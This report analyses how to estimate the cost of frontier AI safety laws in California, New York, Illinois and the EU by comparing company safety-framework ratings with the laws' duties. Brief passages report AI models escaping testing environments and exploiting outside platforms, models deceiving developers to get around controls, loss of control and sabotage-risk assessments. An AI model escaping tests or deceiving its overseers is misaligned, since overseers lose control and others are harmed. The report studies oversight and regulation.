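*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks in far more detail for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

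SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and deliberately set a standard that AI companies do not yet meet. The low scores therefore do not mean that Anthropic does a third of what a law would require. An analyst estimating the cost of a law needs to know the gap between current practice and that law, which may be much smaller.

SaferAI's rule of giving "we may consider" fewer points than "we will" is still useful for cost estimates. A company that says it may bring in outside testers can choose not to, so an analyst should hesitate to count the testers as existing practice.

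A developer's rating also depends heavily on which documents the analyst reads. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments in the frameworks, where Meta's wording was firmer, while other raters also counted things like model cards and safety research.

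### Matching documents to a legal text

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with the safety and security section of the Code's third draft, which had 16 commitments. For each measure under those commitments, the researchers looked for relevant passages in documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

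This is probably the best evidence for the claim that the Code mostly codifies existing practice, but the authors claim much less for it. They warn that the mapping does not indicate legal compliance, and they take no view on what the Code or the companies' policies should contain. They wanted to show regulators and developers which measures had some precedent in the industry.

A relevant passage shows that a company has written about the subject of a measure. The company may still do less than the measure requires, or do it only for some models. The type of document also matters, because a passage in a model card may report a test that took place, while one in a framework is more often a promise.

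Five companies is also a minority of the more than a dozen in the study, so a measure with exactly five matches could still be new to most of them, though some measures will have had more. The EU published the final Code in July 2025, the same month as the mapping, so an analyst also has to check each match against the final wording.

### From documents to deeds

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and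 the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%, but many of the 16 companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are not the ones that frontier AI laws target. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Using the overall average would therefore understate how much the leading developers already do.

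Even the 74% cannot serve as the business-as-usual share in a cost estimate, because the researchers gave every indicator the same weight. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do and only Anthropic got credit for running a programme to detect insider threats, but the two indicators counted equally. The insider-threat programme presumably costs far more, so a company could meet most of the indicators and still face most of the cost of meeting them all.

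The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the companies' average scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. These overall scores are of little use for estimating the cost of a law, because they also reflect matters such as military contracts and whether a company has backed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The risk assessment grades are more useful, because they cover the tests companies have run and leave out their promises.

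The table sets these grades beside the two other sets of scores. A dash means that the study did not cover the company.

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, 2025, Stelling and colleagues | Risk assessment, June 2026, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google, including DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C+ |
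| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | – | 16% | D- |
| Mistral | – | No framework | F |

The differences in testing are large. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind document their evaluation processes, test versions of their models that lack the usual refusals, and have arrangements with outside testers. Meta has expanded its testing but has left out manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments, which had no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess. If these grades reflect what the companies do, a law requiring dangerous-capability evaluations would add much less for the three leaders than for xAI or, where the law covers it, Mistral.

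Even for the leading developers, recording only whether they use outside testing can miss when that testing happens. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it reported that outsiders had finished only after a period of broad internal use. That timing would satisfy a law requiring outside tests before public release, but if the law required them before internal use, OpenAI would have to reorganise its schedule and perhaps wait, which could cost more than the tests.

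### Two opposite errors

An analyst who assumes that developers do everything they have promised will underestimate the added cost of making those promises mandatory. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. An analyst who assumed xAI was keeping its commitment would have concluded that a law requiring model cards would add nothing to its costs.

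The opposite error is to assume that companies don't do what they haven't disclosed, which makes a law look too expensive. A score of zero from Wang and colleagues means only that their search found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight White House commitments obliged companies to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and published nothing about them. Wang and colleagues argue that scoring companies on public evidence is justified because the companies made their commitments in public and professed support for transparency. That is a fair way to judge accountability, but a company's costs do not depend on whether it publicises what it does.

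Surveys can reduce this error. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had either given details of their policies in the institute's survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. But only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and xAI, which had answered earlier ones, was among those that did not.

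Analysts can also wrongly conclude that a practice is absent because they read the wrong document. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, it moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, found that Anthropic's account of the revision never connected the new policy to that document. Someone who read only the new policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped the audits.

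The two errors can make every company's figure wrong yet partly cancel out in the industry total. In an invented example, a law requires two developers to fill 12 security posts each, at $1 million a post. Developer A has promised excellent security but filled only four posts. Developer B has filled all 12 and published nothing.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True added cost | $8m | $0 | $8m |
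| Estimate from public documents | $0 | $12m | $12m |

The analyst would wrongly tell legislators that the whole cost of the law falls on the careful company and none on the careless one. This error is more serious than the estimated total being too high by half, which might be tolerable in a rough calculation.

### Model weights

Both errors are easy to make with the security of model weights, because outsiders can see almost none of it. Someone who relied on METR's count would note that 11 of 12 frameworks cover weight security and conclude that a law requiring it would add very little. The scores from Wang and colleagues would suggest the opposite. Weight security was the commitment on which companies did worst, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but this cannot be right. Only five companies scored above zero and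 none met all three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.)

Neither conclusion is safe. The companies with zeros include Apple, IBM and Nvidia, and it is hard to believe that they do nothing to protect valuable files. Some of the other companies with zeros largely do not develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. METR's 11 frameworks, on the other hand, include xAI's, which SaferAI scored at 0% for security measures because xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" without describing them.

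SaferAI gave Amazon its highest score for security measures, 74%, for almost three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as the top three, with Amazon behind them. The two studies used different documents from different dates, and both measured how much companies had written about security. Neither could measure how hard it would be to steal the model weights. The Future of Life Institute does not try to assess what companies spend on protecting the weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

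Companies have a good reason to say little about their defences, since a detailed account could help an attacker. Most could still publish more than they do. Each of the three indicators Wang and colleagues used for weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

The security of a company's products is not a reliable guide either. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can defend its public service well while leaving its stored weights or training systems exposed. They add that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

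Confidential access to developers' records and systems would help most. A regulator could ask to see staffing and security budgets, and an auditor could test the defences. Until that happens, any estimate of the added cost of weight security has to be a range, which for some developers may run from almost nothing to the full gross cost.

### Building the record

An earlier set of grading materials from the Future of Life Institute (2025) is a model for the record. It listed the measures of the EU Code alongside each company's framework, with the version and date of each document, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 of 14 May 2025. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no document to list. A record for estimating costs should also have a separate row for each practice at each developer, with the level of evidence, the date and the source. The rows below show how this might look.

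| Developer and practice | Level | Evidence | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, assessing the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Confirmed | Outside review of the company's report | March 2026 | METR |
| OpenAI, outside testing of its flagship model | Carried out | Company disclosed that testing ended after broad internal use began | By June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Amazon, protecting model weights | Documented | Almost three pages of security measures in its framework | 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
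| xAI, publishing test results with each model | Promised | Commitment in its framework, but no model card at the release of Grok 4 | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
| Mistral, dangerous-capability evaluations | Unknown | Little public material and no answer to the survey | June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |

An analyst can fill in the record as follows.

1. Take the practices from the law, and split any that differ in cost. Outside testing before public release and outside testing before internal use need separate rows.

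2. Enter the highest level that the evidence supports, and copy out the passage that supports it. Where there is no evidence, enter "unknown", never "no". Where a practice does not apply to a company, enter that instead of giving credit for it. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking with Wang and colleagues, partly because those that make no audio or image models met the indicators automatically.

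3. Write down how much of the practice there is, such as the number of models tested or security posts filled. The cost formula needs quantities, and a grade or a percentage cannot supply them.

4. Date the evidence and keep a copy. Old evidence misleads in both directions. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government, but five developers now have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR's comparison from December 2025 still used the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced two months later. A link is not enough, because the document behind it may change. Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, and two of those changes affected the substance of a commitment.

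A company's own summary of its changes cannot replace the copy. Zhu compared eight revisions with the companies' accounts of them and counted 392 substantive changes. The accounts left out 30% of these and described another 34% only in general terms. These percentages are approximate because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently.

5. Calculate the added cost twice. For the low estimate, assume that developers already do everything the record cannot rule out. For the high estimate, count only practices at the carried-out or confirmed level. With the two invented developers above, and nothing but public documents to go on, the low estimate is zero and the high estimate is $24 million, which leaves plenty of room for the true figure of $8 million. If Developer B then let the analyst see its staffing records, the high estimate would fall to $12 million.

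## What the California, New York and Illinois laws add

The three state laws share most of their text, so an analyst can read California's SB 53 closely and then add the points on which the other two differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and legislators elsewhere used it as one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how New York repealed the version of the RAISE Act it had passed in 2025 and replaced it with an article that takes much of its wording from SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "affiliate" in exactly the same words as SB 53.

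Each duty below falls into one of three groups. It is common practice if most large frontier developers already did substantially the same thing. It is something some developers did if only a few did it or several did part of it. Otherwise, it is new to nearly all of them.

The comparison date is the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so that work done to comply with it does not count as voluntary. However, the European duties had bound developers since August 2025, developers could anticipate SB 53 from September, and some of the evidence dates from 2026. The sorting therefore probably overstates slightly how much developers did voluntarily.

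### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large frontier developer in California has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

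Publishing a safety framework was common practice, and twelve companies had done it by December 2025. Some of those frameworks left out subjects that California's law requires, but a few employees can write the missing pages in weeks.

The act leaves most of the substance to the developer, including which tests to run, where to set the thresholds and how strong the security must be. Suppose Developer A promises that outsiders will test every new model before release, and Developer B writes that it will bring in outsiders when it judges this useful. Both could well satisfy the clause on describing their approach to outside assessment, but Developer A must now pay for outside testing of every model, while Developer B has committed to very little.

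The cost formula assumes that the law sets the required level of each activity, but under SB 53 the developer's own framework sets much of it. The act therefore costs less and changes less at a company with a vague framework than at one with a precise framework.

New York could narrow this freedom. It requires more detailed frameworks than California does, according to METR, and the RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White, lists that power among the act's main features. The office could raise the cost of compliance without another vote in the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, has the much smaller power to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

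It is harder to establish whether developers already followed their frameworks than whether they had them. xAI departed from its framework when it released Grok 4, and outsiders can check few of other companies' promises. It is safest to say that some developers already followed their frameworks. The legal consequences of breaking a framework are a separate cost.

SB 53 also requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version and a justification. Most companies already announced their revisions, but Zhu found the announcements incomplete. Complying will require a careful comparison of the old and new texts, which costs little, and an explanation of changes that a company might have preferred not to mention, which may cost more.

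### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The basic contents are a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Companies that sell access to a model already publish nearly all of this for their customers.

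Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe other steps they took under their framework. Under SB 53, they can include this information in a system card or model card, so a company that already publishes a thorough card need not write a second document. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already publishing thorough cards and that xAI was not.

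The number of reports is uncertain because the duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The developer's framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could therefore have to produce three reports a year or a dozen, depending partly on how it defines the term.

The act requires no transparency report for models that stay inside the company. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for evaluation.

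### Reports to the state

The act also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. Illinois, too, will require developers to send regular summaries to its emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

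Some developers had begun to assess these risks, as Anthropic did in its reports on sabotage, but almost none had sent regular summaries to a state government. For a company that already does the assessment, a summary takes a few days of staff time. For one that does not, the main cost is the assessment itself. A developer cannot skip the assessment and say it has nothing to summarise, because its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework.

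Incident reporting was also new. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Besides actual catastrophes, the definition covers theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, if they cause death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If someone stole a copy of a developer's weights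 and nobody was hurt, the developer would normally have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

In most years, a developer may have nothing to report, so the reports themselves would cost almost nothing. The main cost is being ready to report on time. A 15-day deadline gives a company's ordinary security team time to investigate and its lawyers time to draft the report. Under a 72-hour deadline, someone may have to decide over a weekend whether a strange event meets the legal definition, so the company needs a written procedure, people on call and some practice. Developers with mature security teams will already have most of this for data breaches.

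Developers could meet some state requirements by following federal rules. California's office can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's reporting duty, and a developer that follows that rule satisfies the duty. New York's new office can also approve federal standards as alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, and may not use contracts to stop such reports. It must also tell them about these rights, with a workplace notice or in writing once a year.

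Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Anyone who reports a concern gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. Some developers already had similar channels, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. For a company with a general ethics hotline, the new work is mostly the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors.

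Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among that state's additions. METR adds that Illinois employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency, and that an amendment to the state's general whistleblower law may protect disclosures to the press. New York appears to add less on whistleblowing, since none of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is about whistleblowers.

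These duties require fairly little paperwork. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases four models in a year and has no incidents or complaints must produce ten items: four transparency reports, four summaries of internal-use risks, one framework review and one notice to staff. A developer that already publishes a system card with every model and reviews its framework yearly would have produced five of these anyway, and the other five, the summaries and the staff notice, are short.

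### Filings and fees in Illinois

From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file to run a frontier model in Illinois. It must renew the statement each year and pay a proportionate share of the cost of running the scheme. A developer that operates without a current statement or files false information risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

METR lists the filing among the distinctive parts of the Illinois act, but it is not unique to Illinois, since New York's article has a section titled "Large frontier developer disclosure". The duty is new to every developer in both states, because developers don't file such statements voluntarily. The form is trivial to complete, but the fee may not be trivial, since only a handful of companies will share the cost of the state's work.

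### The Illinois audit

The Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant obligation "with no analog in California or New York law".

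The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must provide whatever the auditor reasonably needs but can insist on security measures such as on-site review and limits on copying.

The resulting report states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It keeps the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

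METR describes this as an audit of procedure, not safety, because the statute does not tell the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework says the company will test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and will tighten the security of the weights if a model scores above a certain level. The auditor would look for the test records, compare the score with the threshold, check that security was tightened if the score exceeded it, and see whether the transparency report summarised the results.

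The auditor would not have to judge whether the test was hard enough or the threshold sensible. A developer could pass with a dangerous model by faithfully following a weak framework, or get a critical report on a safe model for skipping a step. The audit also covers only one section of the act, and incident reporting is in another, so the auditor need not look for incidents that the developer failed to report.

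A procedural audit still has value, because outsiders currently have almost no way of knowing whether developers do what their frameworks describe. Many practices now recorded as "promised" or "carried out" could be recorded as "confirmed". But an audit also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, since each precise promise adds something for the auditor to check and the company to document, and any failure may appear in a published report. Developer B from the earlier example would have a cheaper audit than Developer A and a lower risk of a published failure.

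This duty was new to nearly all developers, since the outside assessments that Brundage and colleagues surveyed were one-off checks. The cost includes the auditor's fee, the staff time needed to collect evidence, and the record-keeping that an audit requires.

### The duties sorted

| Duty | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common practice | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. |
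| Follow the framework | Some developers | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising to share test results. |
| Publish and justify changes to it | Some developers | Companies' own accounts of revisions left out 30% of the substantive changes. |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Common practice | Customers need nearly all of this information anyway. |
| Summarise risk assessments for each new model | Some developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented their testing, but xAI left large gaps. |
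| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | New to nearly all | Some companies assessed these risks, but none had to report them to a state. |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New to nearly all | Companies handled incidents themselves and chose whom to tell. |
| Notify safety staff of their legal rights | New to nearly all | The act created the rights that the notice describes. |
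| Run an anonymous internal channel with regular updates | Some developers | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. |
| File a yearly disclosure and pay fees (Illinois) | New to nearly all | The filing has no purpose apart from the law. |
| Obtain a yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | New to nearly all | Earlier outside reviews were occasional and seldom covered company procedures. |

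Of the five duties that were new to nearly all developers, only the audit is likely to be a substantial yearly expense. The other four are mainly notices, forms and short reports. The largest costs may be in the second row. A company that had promised extensive testing and strong security without delivering them must now either pay for both or weaken the promise and publish its reasons.

### Audits that disappeared from the bills

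Legislators tried several times to require audits before Illinois succeeded. The first attempt was the auditor's certificate in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. State bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed the following July.

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 that month as a transparency bill. For a time the bill also required independent audits starting in 2030, but the text that the Assembly adopted in September, which became law, did not. A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections as the bill's requirements, but no audit. Similarly, the RAISE Act's sponsors first included a yearly audit, but the version that takes effect in January 2027 has none.

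California and New York both dropped audits and lowered their maximum penalties, but kept the duties to publish documents. California also made the internal-use summaries confidential. New York's 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment kept the core transparency requirements largely intact.

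The amendments are useful evidence about which duties the industry thought burdensome, because committee staff in California recorded that they answered the opposition's concerns. When an association objects to an audit but accepts a framework, it reveals a difference between the two that a survey might miss. But the objection may not be mainly about money, since a developer may mind the auditor's fee less than the prospect of an outsider reading its internal records and publishing a critical finding. The record also shows only what the bills' opponents wanted, and most of them were trade associations whose members include many companies that the final laws do not cover. Legislators may also have given up California's audits more readily because the audits were more than four years away.

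Illinois passed its audit requirement with little sign of the same trouble. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. The Illinois Senate adopted four floor amendments, one of which replaced the entire text, before passing the bill in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The version that both chambers approved included the audit. The act's design may have helped, since it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, gives them over a year to prepare, and limits the audit to procedure.

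### What SB 813 and AB 1405 require

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) places its main duties on the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing organisations, and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Designated organisations must submit a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance.

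The act includes a provision that no one has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft that included a state commission on AI standards and safety, and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final act has no such commission, although the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes one.

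SB 813 gives developers one reason to buy an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer worried about lawsuits may find that worth paying for. If many do, they will be buying some of the work behind the Illinois audit anyway, and the Illinois duty will add less cost.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering and paying a yearly fee. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

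Registered auditors must stay independent of the companies they audit. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area within the previous 12 months. They must give the client a signed report that includes the limits of the audit and any gaps in their access. They must also keep their documentation for ten years. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards automatically satisfy many of these rules.

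California's SB 53 does not require audits, so a cost estimate for the current law should include nothing for mandatory audits. Developers can still choose to buy audits of their compliance, but from 2029 they will have to use registered firms, which will probably pass on the cost of registration and record-keeping. For a frontier developer this expense is small and avoidable. The effect on the supply of auditors may be more important, because clear standards could bring more firms into the market. Illinois will not get the full benefit in time for its first audits, which are due a year before California's registry opens.

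### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and there is still little public evidence of what it has changed. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. If it recommends wider definitions and the legislature agrees, the law will reach companies that do less safety work already, and complying with each clause will cost them more.

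In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat several choices that determine cost as still open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They think California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and more complete information about serious incidents. By the time the report came out, three of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so the group's view of the law comes partly from people close to it in both industry and government.

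In its October 2026 report, the American Enterprise Institute defends the law's looseness, arguing that mandated transparency is a better starting point than prescriptive rules because the technology changes too fast for such rules to keep up. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker defence of SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, because a duty to report more events would not tie developers to any particular technology.

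The press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Under SB 53's definition, developers would not have had to report cases where nobody was hurt, the damage was limited and the model had not deceived its developer.

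The release accompanied recommendations, published on November 18, that would go much further than the present law. The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would report more incidents, and officials could cap the use of AI to design its successors. The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These proposals are not binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

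If California adopted the proposals, the sorting above would change most for the leading developers. Their own frameworks now largely determine how much testing the law requires of them. Under the proposals, the state would determine it, and outside testers would judge whether a model meets the state's standard, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. Even Anthropic's or OpenAI's current practices could then fall short of the law in testing and security, where developers spend far more than on reports.

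## What the European Code of Practice adds

European rules leave developers less discretion than SB 53, which largely lets each developer decide how to test its models and protect their weights. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware that holds them. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the most advanced abilities of such models and could do serious harm across European society.

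The Act gives few details, and CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it was unclear what assessing and mitigating these risks meant in practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to supply the details. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter.

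Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. Under Article 55, as quoted by METR, a company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. CSET and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) both go further and describe a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. But the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

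An estimate based on the Code therefore covers the cost of only one way to comply with the Act. Another way might be cheaper, but probably not by much, because CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators will want from companies that don't sign it.

### Substance and form

Where a company's current practice falls short of the Code, the company may have to do new work, such as running a kind of test it has never run, or it may only have to write up existing work for a regulator. The write-up takes lawyers and writers. New work can take testers, computing power and security engineers, and it may delay a release.

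Stelling and colleagues mapped the Code's third draft and found some precedent for most of the measures, but their mapping could not separate the two kinds of gap. Two other assessments seem to disagree with each other. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, wrote that the required framework mirrors those OpenAI and Anthropic already had, and that the Code differs from earlier voluntary schemes mainly in being more specific and enforceable. Prović works at the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. CSET thought the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because Prović was comparing the subjects covered, while CSET was comparing the rigour of the work across the whole industry, including companies that did little testing.

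The Code's definitions favour CSET's view. Signatories must use evaluations and risk models that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. They define best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best. The Code therefore requires more than the accepted norm in these areas, and the required level will rise as research advances. The company with the best methods may comply with methods it would have used anyway, while its rivals have to keep up. Many other measures only have to be "appropriate", which best practice can satisfy.

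The table sorts the main measures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the developers with the most complete testing. Some of the evidence dates from after July 2025, so it may reflect work that the Code prompted.

| Measure | Earlier practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assess harmful manipulation | No company's framework covered all four of the Code's main risks | Substance |
| Justify the remaining risk as acceptable | Frameworks set capability thresholds but seldom estimated harm | Substance, at a cost that depends on depth |
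| Bring in independent evaluators | Outside testing, often with limited access | Substance |
| Meet a minimum security goal | Mostly hidden from outsiders | Unknown |
| Report incidents within set deadlines | Companies chose whom to tell | Mostly form |
| Send the AI Office a model report | Published system cards | Mostly form |
| Give risk staff enough resources | Testing teams, with no public budgets | Probably form |

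### Manipulation and acceptable risk

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means helping someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example by tailoring messages to each person.

Manipulation is the clearest substantive gap between developers' voluntary practices and the Code. In July 2025, AI Frontiers found that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and that Meta's framework left out loss of control. Under the Code, developers must set measurable levels of risk for manipulation, which they can't do without tests. Because the Code stresses influence over long conversations, good tests will probably need human participants, making them slower and more expensive than automated ones. The American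 state laws do not cover manipulation.

For every risk, the developer must decide in advance what level is acceptable. It then tests the model, allows a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail, and goes ahead only if the risk is still acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET considered it critical to set these limits in advance, because a developer that sets them just before a release can easily change them.

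Most published frameworks already set capability thresholds, and many set conditions for halting development. But capability thresholds cover only what a model can do. The Code also requires the developer to work out how the model could lead to harm, and to estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. AI Frontiers calls this a major advance because companies typically just compared test scores with their thresholds.

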